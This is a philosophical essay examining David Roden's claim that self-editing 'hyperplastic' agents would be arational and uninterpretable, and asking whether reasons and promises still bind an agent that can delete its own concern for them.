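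Roden reached this position gradually. In a 2013 blog post, quoted in Sierra's *METAPLASTICITY*, he discussed Omohundro's self-improving machines and suggested that the internal states of a system that could rewire itself might behave like homonyms, which have different meanings in different contexts. His book *Posthuman Life* (2014) gives the definition of a hyperplastic agent, and the 2015 paper sets out the argument from Davidson. By 2018 he was basing the argument on any view that makes mental life depend on the body without being inferable from it. He had also dropped the definition's clause about edits leaving agency intact.

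A 2025 essay adds a ninth step. It argues that no belief or desire of a hyperagent would be protected from editing by its truth, rationality or ethical importance, so the hyperagent would be "arational" and could not regard itself as navigating the space of reasons.

Davidson denied that there are strict laws linking mind and body. The 2018 article says that we can't infer mental facts from physical ones at all, and the 2025 essay says that there are no robust laws or correlations between the two. These later versions of the premise are much stronger, and Davidson's argument doesn't support them.

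### Strict laws and rough ones

Many rough connections between bodies and minds support reliable predictions, even though they have exceptions that nobody can fully list in advance. An anaesthetist knows what dose will keep a patient unconscious for an hour, and most of us know that three glasses of wine tend to make people overconfident about their driving. Roden writes that the agent can't predict its own psychology simply because there are no psychophysical laws, but this doesn't follow if only strict laws are absent.

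The argument therefore depends on Roden's next claim, that rough generalisations work only for creatures whose design stays much the same. Anaesthetics are predictable because patients have had the same kind of nervous system all their lives. If a patient were given a new kind, the usual dose may do nothing. Roden calls a hyperplastic agent "protean". It can't assume that what it learned about itself in one phase will apply in another.

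This is plausible for an agent that rebuilds itself completely. It is much less plausible for one that changes a single link in a million, because what it knew yesterday was about a structure almost identical to today's. Roden's own example is a small change like this. An agent dislikes its unpleasant memories associated with the taste of milk, so it cuts the links to them, and Roden assumes that the thought of milk will then stop bringing them back. That is a prediction about the mental effect of a physical change. If hyperplastic agents could never make such predictions, this agent couldn't do what the example describes.

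Perhaps the agent begins with useful knowledge of itself, which goes out of date as the edits accumulate. How soon this happens depends on how often the agent edits itself. Suppose each edit has a one in a thousand chance of accidentally removing a given belief. The belief then has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a hundred edits, and an even chance of surviving 693. An agent that edited itself once a week would take thirteen years to make 693 edits, while one that edited itself every second would take under twelve minutes. The slow agent can rely on "I will go on believing this unless I find evidence against it" about as well as most people can.

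Roden could object that these figures assume a steady, known risk, which a thoroughly changeable agent wouldn't have. But the definition of hyperplasticity only says what the agent can change, not how much or how often it does. An agent that can edit everything may hold nearly all of itself fixed, and the argument for goal preservation gives many agents a reason to. It might also avoid edits whose mental effects it couldn't foresee, because it wants to know what it will be like next week. Roden says in 2018 that hyperplastic agents would have no constant structure except hyperplasticity itself, but the definition supports only the weaker claim that they don't need to have any other.

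### Finding out without laws

If the agent's mental states depend on its physical state, as the first premise says, then restoring exactly the same physical state in the same surroundings should restore the same beliefs. The agent can use this to undo a risky edit without relying on any psychophysical laws. Before making the edit, it can store a complete record of its structure outside itself and set a timer to restore that structure after an hour.

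This makes the agent forget whatever it learned during the hour. It also couldn't protect its beliefs by keeping its physical state constant, because learning anything changes that state. To keep most of its beliefs while it learns, the agent must assume that similar structures have similar minds, which is a stronger assumption than that minds depend on physical structure. The assumption is reasonable for small changes in a well-designed system, though a single small change can sometimes have a large effect.

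The agent could learn its future beliefs more directly by asking, though the fourth step assumes that it has to work them out from a physical description. People almost always find out what others think by watching them and talking to them, without knowing anything about their neurons. Davidson's own theory of understanding starts from the same kind of evidence. He imagined a "radical interpreter" who has to make sense of a speaker with no dictionary and no prior knowledge of what the speaker believes. Following a principle of charity, she assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things nearby, and assigns meanings and beliefs accordingly.

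A hyperplastic agent could make a copy of itself, edit the copy and interview it. If the copy drinks a glass of milk and asks for another, the edit has probably worked. Roden denies that hyperplastic agents are radically interpretable, because the principle of charity belongs to the psychology he thinks they would have outgrown. But charity fails only when a creature is too incoherent to make sense of, or changes faster than the interpreter can collect evidence. A copy left unchanged for a week would give the interpreter a week to collect evidence. The method would be slow, since each new kind of edit might need a new copy, and it would miss any effect that took more than a week to appear. The agent would still learn far more from it than the sixth step allows.

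### What a functionalist would say

The argument so far assumes Davidson's premise, which functionalists don't accept. They hold that a belief is whatever state plays a certain role in the agent. The belief that it is raining, for instance, is a state that wet windows tend to cause and that, together with a wish to stay dry, tends to make the agent look for an umbrella. If so, an agent that knows its own functional organisation can in principle work out what it will believe after an edit by checking which states will then play which roles. Roden's definition gives the agent control over its functional as well as its physical structure, so on a functionalist view it can edit its beliefs as such.

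His remark about homonyms still applies, because the part that a circuit plays depends on the circuits around it. Just as "gift" means a present in English but poison in German, a circuit can come to carry a different belief after an edit elsewhere, even if the circuit itself is unchanged. So an agent that wrote out its utility function, as Omohundro expected, would have to preserve both the text and whatever reads it to protect its goals. To a functionalist, this is one more thing to calculate. The calculation may be enormous, and some questions about what a rewritten program will do have no general method of solution, but these are ordinary difficulties of self-prediction and don't show that physical facts can't explain the mind.

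A follower of Davidson will answer that no list of causes and effects can settle whether a set of beliefs makes sense. The two sides disagree about this, and nothing about self-editing will decide between them. Roden's argument works only if the disagreement matters in practice, and it isn't clear that it does. A complete wiring diagram of Helen might not settle whether she disbelieves in the murderer or is too shocked to act, but her friends still manage to understand her.

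### Losing a belief to an edit

If the agent did edit itself constantly and its beliefs were as insecure as Roden thinks, would it have left the space of reasons?

A stroke can erase even a person's best-supported belief, just as self-modification can erase an agent's. Nobody can rule out having a stroke, yet we don't conclude that humans are arational. Evidence for a belief supports holding it now, whether or not one will still hold it tomorrow. A patient about to go under general anaesthetic can be certain that she will have no opinions in an hour and still have good reasons for her present ones.

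Edits are more frequent than strokes, at least for the agents Roden has in mind, and this matters because reasoning takes time. Suppose an agent is working through a proof of forty lines and must keep each line in mind until the end. It makes one edit after each line, and each edit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of removing any given line from its memory. By the time it writes down the fortieth line, there is a 54 per cent chance that it has lost at least one of the others. It would be even more likely to lose a promise that it made in spring and had to keep in autumn. This part of Roden's worry seems sound to me, because an agent can't follow reasons over a period in which it can't hold on to its thoughts. But there is a fairly obvious remedy, which is to finish the proof before making the next edit.

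Deliberate deletion is a different threat. If an agent deletes every belief it finds uncomfortable, the ones that remain are those it doesn't mind having, and it would be strange to say that it holds them because of the evidence. But again, this objection applies only to how the agent uses its power. Someone who owns a memory-erasing drug but never takes it believes things on the evidence as much as anyone else does.

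Failing to predict one's beliefs is also different from failing to be answerable for them. Wolfendale (2018), in *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*, credits Kant with asking what it takes to count as responsible for getting mental representations right, where Descartes had asked what kind of substance could have them. Kant's question defines the knowing subject by that status and the capacities it requires. On this view, someone who says that Lima is the capital of Peru takes responsibility for being right about it, however likely they are to forget it by next year. A hyperplastic agent could do the same, provided it could notice and correct its mistakes. That would require some stability, but not the ability to predict its own psychology.

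Wolfendale is one of several philosophers who want to separate rationality from the human animal. He tries to explain how the norms of reason can be autonomous even though a particular species, with its languages and tools, happens to put them into practice. If he is right, an agent could remain in the space of reasons after a large change in what it is made of. It is harder to say whether the norms would still bind an agent that could delete its concern for them than whether such an agent could predict its own beliefs.

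### The Agenda

Roden argues that a hyperplastic agent's Agenda, the aims that its edits are meant to serve, must describe states that the agent can infer from its physical constitution. Entries might include "cut link 417" or "keep this circuit below 40 degrees". He says aims like "stop being afraid of dogs" and "care more about music" wouldn't work, because the agent can't tell which physical arrangement would fulfil them.

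Roden's agent still plans in much the same sense as a chess program does. It has a model of itself, represents arrangements that don't yet exist, and picks the edits that would bring them about. Plant roots don't plan in this sense, and Wolfendale uses them as an example of how a system can pursue what look like aims without representing them. Roots grow as if they were searching for water and nutrients, but hormonal signals guide them through a network of feedback loops, and nothing in the plant represents the soil, the water or the stones in the way. If the Agenda were like that, the word would only name the direction in which the agent tended to change.

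The argument also confuses what a plan is about with what kind of state it is. A surgeon's plan to remove a tumour is only about flesh and instruments, but the surgeon's intention to carry it out is a state of mind. Similarly, an Agenda that is only about links and temperatures might still consist of desires, and Roden himself describes the Agenda in terms of what the agent wishes. If his reasoning succeeds, the agent can't usefully aim at having certain beliefs or feelings, but it may still want link 417 cut, believe that a particular tool will cut it, and use the tool for that reason.

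He could reply that the agent has no idea whether it will still want the link cut after its next edit. That would cast doubt on whether the Agenda can guide a series of edits, since it must survive each of them to do so. If it does survive, along with the machinery that reads it, an observer who has discovered what is on it can predict that the agent will cut link 417 when it gets the chance. The observer can also explain this by what the agent wants, which is intentional psychology applied to an unusual range of subjects. If the Agenda doesn't survive, or keeps its wording but changes its meaning, the agent has a succession of unrelated impulses and no plan.

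One objection to the possibility of hyperagents, which Roden calls Self-Ruin, is that any embodied agent that altered itself on a large scale without a rational plan would soon fall apart. Hyperagents are supposed to be arational, so they couldn't have such a plan. In the 2025 essay Roden answers that their method of choosing edits has to be reliable but needn't be rational, just as a map can reliably show where the cliffs are without being rational. He admits that keeping a reliable self-model up to date before every edit would not be trivial, even apart from the regress of self-models and the amount of computation.

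This is a good reply to the objection, since immune systems keep animals alive without deliberating. But it is hard to reconcile with his main argument. A map is useful only if it is accurate, so an agent that wants to stay hyperplastic must make sure it will still have an accurate model of itself after each edit. It must therefore infer, from its future physical structure, what some of its future states will represent. If it can do this for maps, he needs to explain why it can't do the same for beliefs.

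Davidson would point to a real difference between maps and beliefs. We judge a map by comparing its marks with the terrain, but to attribute a belief we must also consider whether it makes sense alongside everything else the agent thinks. Even so, a functionalist would say that an agent already has beliefs and desires if it has accurate maps of itself and its surroundings, a lasting Agenda, and a reliable tendency to do whatever the maps show will fulfil that Agenda. A non-functionalist would still find it very convenient to talk as if it had them.

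Such an agent would even have access to many of the facts that are normative reasons, since most of these aren't about psychology. In the earlier example, an agent's bad memories of milk protect it from an allergy. The fact that milk will make it ill is about milk and the agent's body, and could appear on the map in purely physical terms. If the agent then leaves the links alone, the Agenda's vocabulary doesn't settle whether it recognised a reason to keep them or some mechanism merely blocked the edit.

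### Agents that nobody could recognise

Roden applies the word "uninterpretable" more widely to "posthumans", his name for powerful nonhuman agents that might emerge from human technology. In *dark posthumanism the weird template* (2016), a blog post that reproduces part of one of his essays, he accepts the philosopher Ray Brassier's reminder that a thing can exist independently of our minds and still be intelligible to us. He claims only that some posthumans might be "effectively uninterpretable". A reader's comment under the post sensibly suggests asking what that can mean. It might mean that humans could never work out what the agent thought, or that it had no thoughts to work out.

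In the 2025 essay, Roden approaches this by way of two principles about agency, each of which sounds harmless:

- **The Observability Assumption.** Under favourable circumstances, an observer can tell what beliefs, desires and intentions an agent has.
- **Recursive Improvement.** If you enhance the agency of any agent, the result is an agent.

The Observability Assumption comes from Davidson's essay "Rational Animals", and Roden reads "observer" as "human observer". It conflicts with Recursive Improvement in the case of a woman who gradually gains control over herself. She learns to switch off a headache, then to edit single memories, and finally to alter any part of herself. If each stage enhances her agency, then by Recursive Improvement she is an agent at the end. But if Roden is right about hyperplasticity, no human could tell by then what she believed or wanted, even in the best conditions,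 so by the Observability Assumption she is not an agent.

Roden claims only that Recursive Improvement seems no worse a hunch than its rival, and he asks why every possible agent should look like an agent to us. If both principles belong to our basic understanding of agency, that understanding is incoherent, and we can't use it to set limits on what posthumans could be like.

Both halves of the conflict are open to doubt. The claim that nobody could read the woman depends on the argument about psychophysical laws, and favourable circumstances might include her agreeing to stay the same for a month. More control over oneself also may not always mean more agency. Repeated sharpening makes a knife sharper each time, until no blade is left. A defender of Observability can accept Recursive Improvement and say that the last few stages weren't improvements. Roden would need an independent reason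 to think they were.

Roden holds that the thin, self-maintaining kind of agency comes in degrees, which he calls "functional autonomy". By that measure, the woman's agency may well have grown at every stage. But Davidson's principle concerns agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, and one can coherently say that she has gained one kind of agency and lost another. Roden also doubts that all agents must maintain themselves, since a hyperplastic agent might have no fixed boundary or normal state to maintain. If he gives up that condition too, it becomes hard to say what has been enhanced.

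The 2018 article presents the problem as a dispute between two sea monsters, Scylla and Charybdis. Scylla says that hyperplastic agents are real agents, so the concept of agency covers some things we can't recognise as agents. Charybdis finds this absurd and says that being an agent means being recognisable as one. In general, a thing can belong to a category even if we can't recognise that it does. For example, a dinosaur that left no trace was still a dinosaur. Charybdis's objection therefore works only if agency is an exception. For Davidson it is, because having beliefs partly consists in being open to interpretation.

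Roden replies that this account leaves the interpreter unexplained. If an agent is whatever a competent interpreter would count as one, we have to know who the interpreter is and what makes it competent, and answering "another agent" would be circular. Without an answer, Charybdis amounts to the claim that agents are whatever we call agents, given our practices, which is little help with beings who don't share those practices.

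The objection that Roden calls Agency-Elimination supports Charybdis's position. If a hyperagent has no beliefs or intentions, it has no agency, so the idea of a hyperagent contradicts itself. Roden dismisses this objection because he thinks it rests on the Observability Assumption or something similar, which is the point in dispute. That seems too quick, because many philosophers think that to act is to do something with an intention, and they can think this without any view on whether other people could discover the intention. Roden's better reply is the thin notion of agency, on which the hyperagent is still an agent because it keeps itself going. But then he has to admit that this kind of agency doesn't include the capacity to act on reasons.

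Kasper Raus, reviewing *Posthuman Life*, makes a related complaint about the book's general account of agents. He wants more on the difference between agency and moral agency, since even if posthumans could be agents, it doesn't follow that they could be moral agents. He also thinks that Roden's picture of morality, which emphasizes reflecting and deliberating about one's principles, leaves out motivation and emotion.

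In 2018, Roden described the argument from hyperplasticity as "salutary not demonstrative", a way of showing that our ideas about agency may be too parochial to apply widely. The argument does make that plausible, but more is needed to show that a hyperagent would be arational, and Roden's attack on the Observability Assumption makes this harder to establish. If an agent must be interpretable, then a hyperagent that nobody could interpret has no beliefs, but it also isn't an agent in Davidson's sense. If interpretability isn't required, such a hyperagent might still have beliefs and reasons for them.

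## Do reasons bind an agent that can edit away its concern for them?

In spring, an agent promises its neighbour that it will mend her roof in October, and she sends a builder away because of the promise. By October, the repair would cost the agent a week of much better paid work. It still cares about keeping its promises, but it knows which of its circuits carry this concern and could delete them tonight. Tomorrow it would stay at home and feel no discomfort. (If Roden's argument about psychophysical laws were right, the agent couldn't be sure of this, but let's suppose that it can.)

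Does the promise still give the agent a reason to help after the edit, and did the agent have a reason not to make the edit? The answers depend on what makes something a normative reason, which philosophers disagree about.

### If reasons depend on desires

Bernard Williams argued in 1979 that you have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead you to it from what you already care about. He counted desires, loyalties, projects and habits of feeling among these motives. Deliberation also has to correct your mistakes. In his example, a man who wants a gin and tonic has a bottle of petrol that he thinks is gin. He has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, because he wouldn't want to if he knew what it was.

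On this view, the agent has a reason to mend the roof until it makes the edit, because its concern for promises can lead it to conclude that it should. After the edit, it can no longer reach that conclusion from that concern. It may still have other motives for mending the roof, such as liking its neighbour or wanting to borrow her ladder, and a fine-grained edit would leave these in place. To remove the reason completely, the agent would have to delete every motive that could lead it to mend the roof.

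Whether it has a reason not to make the edit depends on what exactly it cares about. Suppose the lost week counts as −10.

- If the agent wants the promise kept, a broken promise might count as −15 whether or not the agent will mind. Mending the roof scores −10, while deleting the concern and staying at home scores −15, so it should mend the roof.
- If it only wants to avoid feeling guilty, deleting the concern and staying at home scores 0, so it should make the edit.
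- It might want to keep promises only for as long as it cares about them, as people want dinner only for as long as they are hungry. Losing your appetite doesn't frustrate your wish for dinner, and the edit wouldn't frustrate this wish either. It scores 0 again.

Most people who care about promises seem to be like the first agent. If you offered them a pill against guilt, they would point out that the roof would still leak. Williams could accept that such an agent has a reason against the edit, even if it sees no special value in staying the same. A reason to do something is normally also a reason not to make yourself unable to do it. A promise to drive a friend to the airport, for example, gives you a reason to stay sober.

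If the agent makes the edit anyway, it ignores a reason it has at that moment. But the next day it may have no reason to mend the roof, in which case staying at home is no further mistake. Williams accepted results like this. He discussed a man who treats his wife badly and has no motive that could lead him to stop. Williams thought we can call this man cruel and selfish, but can't truly say that he has a reason to be nicer to her. The neighbour could likewise call the agent faithless. Still, it seems odd that her claim to its help should depend on its motives. Adaptive preferences raise a similar worry, though the person harmed in those cases is usually the one who adapts, rather than someone else like the neighbour.

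### If reasons do not depend on desires

Parfit and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon hold that normative reasons needn't be connected to what the agent wants. Parfit argued that if all reasons came from desires, someone with no desire to avoid agony tomorrow might have no reason to avoid it, which he found impossible to believe. On Scanlon's account of promising, the neighbour has a claim on the agent because it deliberately led her to count on its help, knowing that she wanted to be sure of it, and she hasn't released it from the promise. Deleting the agent's concern changes none of these facts, so the agent still has a reason to mend the roof.

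The edit does change the agent's ability to respond to that reason. If the agent removed only the motive, it would still judge that the promise counts in favour of going, but the judgement would not motivate it. If it removed the judgement too, it would think about promises as an anthropologist thinks about another culture's taboo. It would know the rules and could predict who would be angry, but it would not see a promise as a reason to act.

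John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offer a way to measure this loss in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They ask whether the process that produces an action, which they call its mechanism, responds to reasons. The mechanism must be receptive, meaning it would recognise a range of reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral ones. It need only be weakly reactive, meaning that in at least one possible situation the agent would have a good reason to act differently and would act on it. They set the second standard low because they think a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any.

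An agent that removed only its motive may well meet this low standard. It recognises the reason to go, and it would presumably go for a million dollars. Alfred Mele objected to the standard with the case of an agoraphobic man who won't leave his house even for his daughter's wedding, but would leave if it were on fire. His willingness to escape a fire doesn't seem to show that he could have gone to the wedding. The objection is even stronger for an agent with fine control over itself. Such an agent can switch off its response to one kind of reason and leave its responses to all the others intact, so its willingness to go for money is no evidence that it can go because it promised.

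Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be the agent's own. If a scientist secretly implants a new way of deliberating in someone, the victim isn't responsible for the actions that result. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which includes seeing themselves, on good evidence, as fair targets of praise and blame for what it leads them to do. An agent that chose and installed its own mechanism would usually meet this condition. But it could also delete its view of itself as a fair target of blame, which looks like an easy way to escape responsibility.

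Their account can answer this by tracing responsibility back in time. A drunk driver may be unable to respond to anything by the time he crashes, but he is responsible because he could respond when he decided to drink. The agent could respond to reasons on the night of the edit, so the neighbour can blame it for her wet ceiling. However, tracing doesn't restore the capacity, so the agent can deserve blame for how it used a normative agency it no longer has.

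The loss needn't be permanent. If reasons don't depend on desires, the agent has a reason to restore its concern, and it might discover this through the kinds of reason it can still recognise. It might notice that its neighbour is getting wet, ask why she has no builder, and learn from its records what it did. But if it had also deleted its interest in such questions, it would probably need someone else's help to recover.

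### Does being an agent carry norms of its own?

Constitutivists try to explain why some norms bind everyone by deriving them from what it is to be an agent, rather than from contingent desires or independent facts about reasons (Ferrero, *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, 2009). The rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play, but in some sense we can't help being agents, so norms that belonged to agency would bind us unconditionally.

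The philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds that an agent must unify itself in order to act, which requires acting on principles it could will as universal laws. David Velleman holds that all agents, simply by being agents, aim to understand themselves. The two views seem to treat the promise differently. The agent's principle might be to delete its concern for a promise whenever keeping it becomes costly. If everyone could do this and did, nobody would rely on promises and making them would be pointless. Korsgaard can therefore object to the edit much as Kant objected to false promises. Velleman's view gives less support for objecting. An agent that cares about promises but breaks one by staying at home will find its own behaviour puzzling, while an agent that has deleted the concern can explain why it stayed.

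David Enoch objected in 2006 that agency may be as optional as chess. He imagined a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without whatever aim the constitutivist attributes to all agents. If we tell it that it can't count as an agent without trying to unify itself, it can reply that it is happy not to be one. Constitutivists would then have to give it a reason to be an agent, and that reason couldn't come from agency.

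Ferrero argues that agency differs from chess in two ways. It has a wider "jurisdiction" than any other activity, because playing chess, giving it up and choosing another game are all exercises of agency. It is also closed under reflection. Weighing reasons is something agents do, so you can't stop being an agent while you consider whether to be one, as you can stop playing chess while you consider whether to play. A shmagent that argues with us is therefore already an agent, and one that only makes the right noises, as a parrot might, poses no challenge. Enoch also suggested that a shmagent might take part half-heartedly, like someone who goes through the motions of chess at gunpoint. Ferrero replies that going through the motions on purpose is itself an exercise of agency.

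Even so, Ferrero allows that an agent can deliberately stop being one, for example by suicide or by turning itself into a lesser kind of creature. While it is deciding to do this, it still weighs reasons and takes means to its ends. Agency is therefore inescapable in this sense even for an agent that can redesign itself, and the norms of agency bind it whenever it deliberates about an edit. But those norms don't by themselves require it to remain an agent, and they don't bind what exists afterwards if that is no longer an agent.

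This makes it hard to explain why the promise still binds the agent. If the agent could lose its concern for promises and still be an agent, the concern isn't part of what makes it one, and constitutivists may be unable to say why it should keep that concern. If it couldn't, deleting the concern destroys the agent, so no one remains who ought to mend the roof. The best reply is that the edited agent might be a defective agent that still ought to keep its word, just as an irregular heart is still a heart. Ferrero allows for this, since he thinks constitutivists can reason even with "massively defective" agents that haven't yet stepped outside agency. But an agent that edits itself in small steps could approach that boundary gradually, and constitutivists would have to say where it lies.

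Constitutivists may not have to show that anyone has a reason to be an agent. Paakkunainen argues in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if nothing gave them a reason to be agents. If those included a reason to keep promises, it would also count against an agent editing away its concern for promises, just as having promised someone a lift to the airport counts against drinking beforehand.

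### Becoming a shmagent

Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, accepts Ferrero's reply for beings who are already agents, but describes others who could ask Enoch's question from outside agency. Leffler's "Martians" are intelligent and well informed, and they weigh facts for and against what they might do. Beliefs and desires move them, but universal principles play no part in their psychology, so by Korsgaard's standard they aren't agents and have no reasons. Yet if something would hurt a Martian, and the Martian gives this fact some weight in deciding what to do, the Martian certainly seems to have a reason. Leffler thinks we should want one explanation for the Martians' reasons and ours, so a theory that can't explain theirs is probably wrong about ours too.

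Constitutivists could reply that the Martians are another kind of agent with another kind of reason, as Korsgaard says of animals. Leffler finds this unconvincing because we can imagine the Martians to be as similar to us as we like, except for the one feature the theory requires.

Leffler grants that it may be psychologically impossible for us to become shmagents. An agent that can alter any part of itself doesn't have this limitation. It could remove the role that universal principles play in its choices while keeping its intelligence, its knowledge and its ability to weigh facts. It could then ask whether to change back, and the leaking roof might be one of the facts it considers. Ferrero's argument works against a shmagent that has to borrow an agent's powers to argue with us, but it is much less effective against one that kept enough of those powers when it modified itself.

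Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, offers constitutivists a more modest position that starts from the fact that agents can redesign themselves. He builds on Elijah Millgram's view that people are "serial hyperspecializers", who can reprogram themselves for one demanding way of life after another, such as being an engineer, a comics inker or a professor of French. If agents decide how to live, they can always dispute whether a particular principle is part of agency. Walden compares this with art, whose boundaries artists and audiences never finish arguing about. But art still has limits, because there are things nobody would recognise as art. New ways of life also depend on recognition, since you can't be a professor if no student or university treats you as one. Walden suggests that agents must therefore give other people some standing in how they live, which might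 support a morality based on mutual agreement.

The edited agent can't declare itself a good neighbour who ignores promises unless the woman with the leaking roof accepts this, but it could give up being a neighbour. Walden argues that even a hermit depends on others in a weak sense, because something must let a hypothetical spectator recognise the life as a hermit's. But a hypothetical spectator, unlike the woman, doesn't need anything from the agent. Walden calls his argument a sketch, and to cover this case it would need to show that agents owe something to the actual people they have dealt with.

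### Is coherence optional too?

Constitutivism seems more plausible for structural rationality than for promises. If an agent intends to mend the roof, believes it must buy slates to do so, and doesn't intend to buy any, we may wonder whether it really intends to mend the roof. But in *Rationality, Shmationality*, Leffler (2024) extends the shmagency objection to these norms. He argues that constitutivist accounts of them also fail to explain why there couldn't be beings very much like agents that lack the features that give the norms their force.

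Thoma's *Advice for the Steady* (2017) reaches a related conclusion from within decision theory. The orthodox theory requires agents to have complete and transitive preferences, to choose what they most prefer, and to ignore whatever two gambles have in common when choosing between them. Decision theorists usually defend these requirements as part of taking the best means to one's ends. Thoma argues that this defence works only for agents who want their choice dispositions to be stable over time and across situations.

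For example, the traveller with circular preferences, who loses money by repeatedly trading her ticket, is usually advised to give up those preferences. But she could protect her money equally well by keeping them and changing one briefly, just before the swap that would leave her worse off. On Thoma's account, the objection to this is that it would frustrate her desire for stable dispositions, if she has one.

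People can rarely adjust a preference on demand, so the usual advice suits them, but an agent that can edit itself could do it every time, and could also delete any desire for stability. If Thoma is right, the standard requirements of coherence bind an agent only through a desire it could remove, much as promises do on Williams's theory. The proof that a realistic agent keeps its values would then apply only to some self-editing agents, because it is about agents that maximise expected utility. Most agents with long projects would probably want some stability, but not necessarily in every preference. An agent that spends a century building a cathedral needs stable plans for the cathedral, but could manage with unstable preferences about where to spend the summer.

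### Promises as moves in a public game

Robert Brandom treats norms as social. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he describes language as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which speakers keep score of each other's commitments and entitlements. When the agent says that it will mend the roof, it makes a commitment that its neighbour can hold it to. She can ask why it hasn't come and judge whether its answer is good enough. The agent can't cancel the commitment by deleting its own concern, because other people are keeping score too.

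But what makes it true that their rule is "keep your promises" and not some other rule? Roden, in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, calls this the norm-grounding problem. Brandom thinks norms exist only because creatures treat each other's performances as correct or incorrect. Since he wants to use norms to explain what it is to have beliefs and intentions, he must describe this treatment without assuming that the creatures already have beliefs or intentions.

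Roden shows the difficulty with an example from Saul Kripke's book on Wittgenstein. Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Let *x* quus *y* be the ordinary sum if both numbers are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise. So 68 plus 57 is 125, but 68 quus 57 is 5. Everything you have done so far fits both rules, so your past behaviour can't show which one you were following. The promise raises the same problem. If the agent has kept every promise so far and has never edited itself, its record fits both "keep your promises" and "keep your promises unless you have deleted your concern for them".

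We could try to settle what counts as correct by what people are disposed to do, including in situations they haven't met. Brandom rejects this because people can break a rule but can't act against their own dispositions, so the theory would make mistakes impossible. After the edit, the agent is disposed to stay at home, so staying at home would count as correct. C. B. Martin and John Heil reply that something can block a real disposition, so a person disposed to add correctly still sometimes gives a wrong answer. This reply could cover an agent that had temporarily switched off its concern for promises, but not one that had deleted the concern, because no disposition would be left to block.

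Brandom's own proposal adds sanctions. In his example, a ticket-taker lets people through a door when they hand over a ticket, and he gives them permission by treating the ticket as permission. Roden, following the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, answers that the ticket-taker's behaviour fits many rules too. He might be following a rule that admits everyone, or one that admits only ticket-holders born within five miles, or he might be mistakenly breaking a rule that admits nobody. Similarly, if the villagers stop speaking to the agent, they might be punishing it for breaking a promise, for editing itself, or for staying indoors on a dry day. We could settle this by supposing that they think "it broke its promise", but that assumes the kind of thought Brandom was trying to explain.

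Brandom's defenders have replied in several ways. Joseph Heath suggested that a norm arises when two creatures come to expect each other's sanctions and settle into one pattern of behaviour, but an expectation already seems to be a mental state with content. Others appeal to an ideal interpreter, which invites the objection Roden also makes to Davidson, that the interpreter remains unexplained. *Implicit Norms* answers Hattiangadi with a different account of sanctions and an expressivist reading of Brandom. (Expressivists hold, roughly, that calling something correct expresses an attitude towards it rather than reporting a further fact.) Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, thinks Brandom's book can avoid both reducing norms to something else and arguing in a circle, but only if we correct Brandom's description of what he is doing.

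*Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020), an online essay, offers the most useful defence for the promise case. It concedes that behaviour never fixes a norm completely, but argues that dispositions and sanctions may rule out enough alternatives for us to speak of norms, and that later decisions can make the norms more definite. Brandom's later work gives the example of a judge, who must apply existing law but also develops it by finding a reading that fits earlier rulings. Until agents could delete their concern for promises, nobody had to decide whether doing so released them from those promises. Once the case arises, the villagers can consider what they have said about people who got drunk to avoid an obligation. They would probably decide that the edit is no excuse and that their rule had always meant this.

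Even if Roden's objection succeeds, it would show only that Brandom hasn't explained how norms could arise among creatures without thoughts, and the agent would still be bound by its promise. The quus problem affects human beings just as much, and they still hold each other to promises. Roden concludes that Brandom's theory gives us no grounds for saying that every possible agent must belong to a community that exchanges reasons. That seems right, but an agent that has made a promise already belongs to such a community. The community can't make the agent care, though. And if every member deleted the same concern, nobody would be keeping score, so on Brandom's view the commitment might lapse.

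### Reason as the power to revise

Wolfendale takes much from Brandom and agrees that norms are indispensable but not metaphysically mysterious. His essay collection *The Revenge of Reason* (2025) presents reason as the ability to keep revising the rules by which we think and live. This ability lets us challenge any assumption or concept in theoretical matters, and it gives us autonomy in practical matters because we can rethink any desire, principle or project. Wolfendale thinks we construct ourselves by dealing with conflicts among our beliefs and motives, rather than having an authentic self from the start. His example is the mathematical physicist Jonathan Gorard, who had always been the cleverest person in the room until another student immediately solved a problem he had been struggling with. Gorard realised that he wasn't who he had thought he was, and this freed him to work on applied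 problems he found more interesting.

An agent that can alter any part of itself may still lack this freedom. Gorard changed direction because he had learned something about himself, whereas the agent has learned only that keeping its promise in October would be inconvenient. If it deletes its concern, it removes the conflict between the promise and the paid work before deciding which matters more. It could instead think the conflict through. It might conclude that the promise was foolish and ask its neighbour to release it, or that it wants to be someone who keeps its word. An edit that carried out such a conclusion would be much closer to what Wolfendale means by revision.

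His earlier essay suggests why an agent that loses one concern might still recognize the reason it responded to. We evolved to judge weights on Earth, but the concept of mass lets us work out what things would weigh elsewhere. Language makes such inferences possible because there is no limit in principle to what a sentence can be relevant to. An agent that no longer feels moved by a promise might similarly infer, from what it said in spring, that it ought to help.

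However, being able to talk about reasons may not be enough to understand them. In the review *Artificial reason*, Newson (2026) notes that Wolfendale ties reason to language but denies that large language models make real inferences, comparing them to trained parrots. Newson asks what makes a system capable of understanding reasons, if language doesn't. The edited agent raises the same question, because it might discuss its obligations just as fluently after losing whatever enabled it to understand them.

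Wolfendale does think one demand binds every autonomous being. He argues that since something must matter to us, we should care about our own freedom and other people's, whatever else we want. This would count against deleting one's ability to revise one's goals. It might also protect the neighbour, who made her own plans around the promise. Newson objects that we are then not free to give up our freedom, and that we have a final goal after all, to keep revising our goals. The argument also seems incomplete, because something could matter to an agent without anyone's freedom mattering to it. The agent might care only about paid work.

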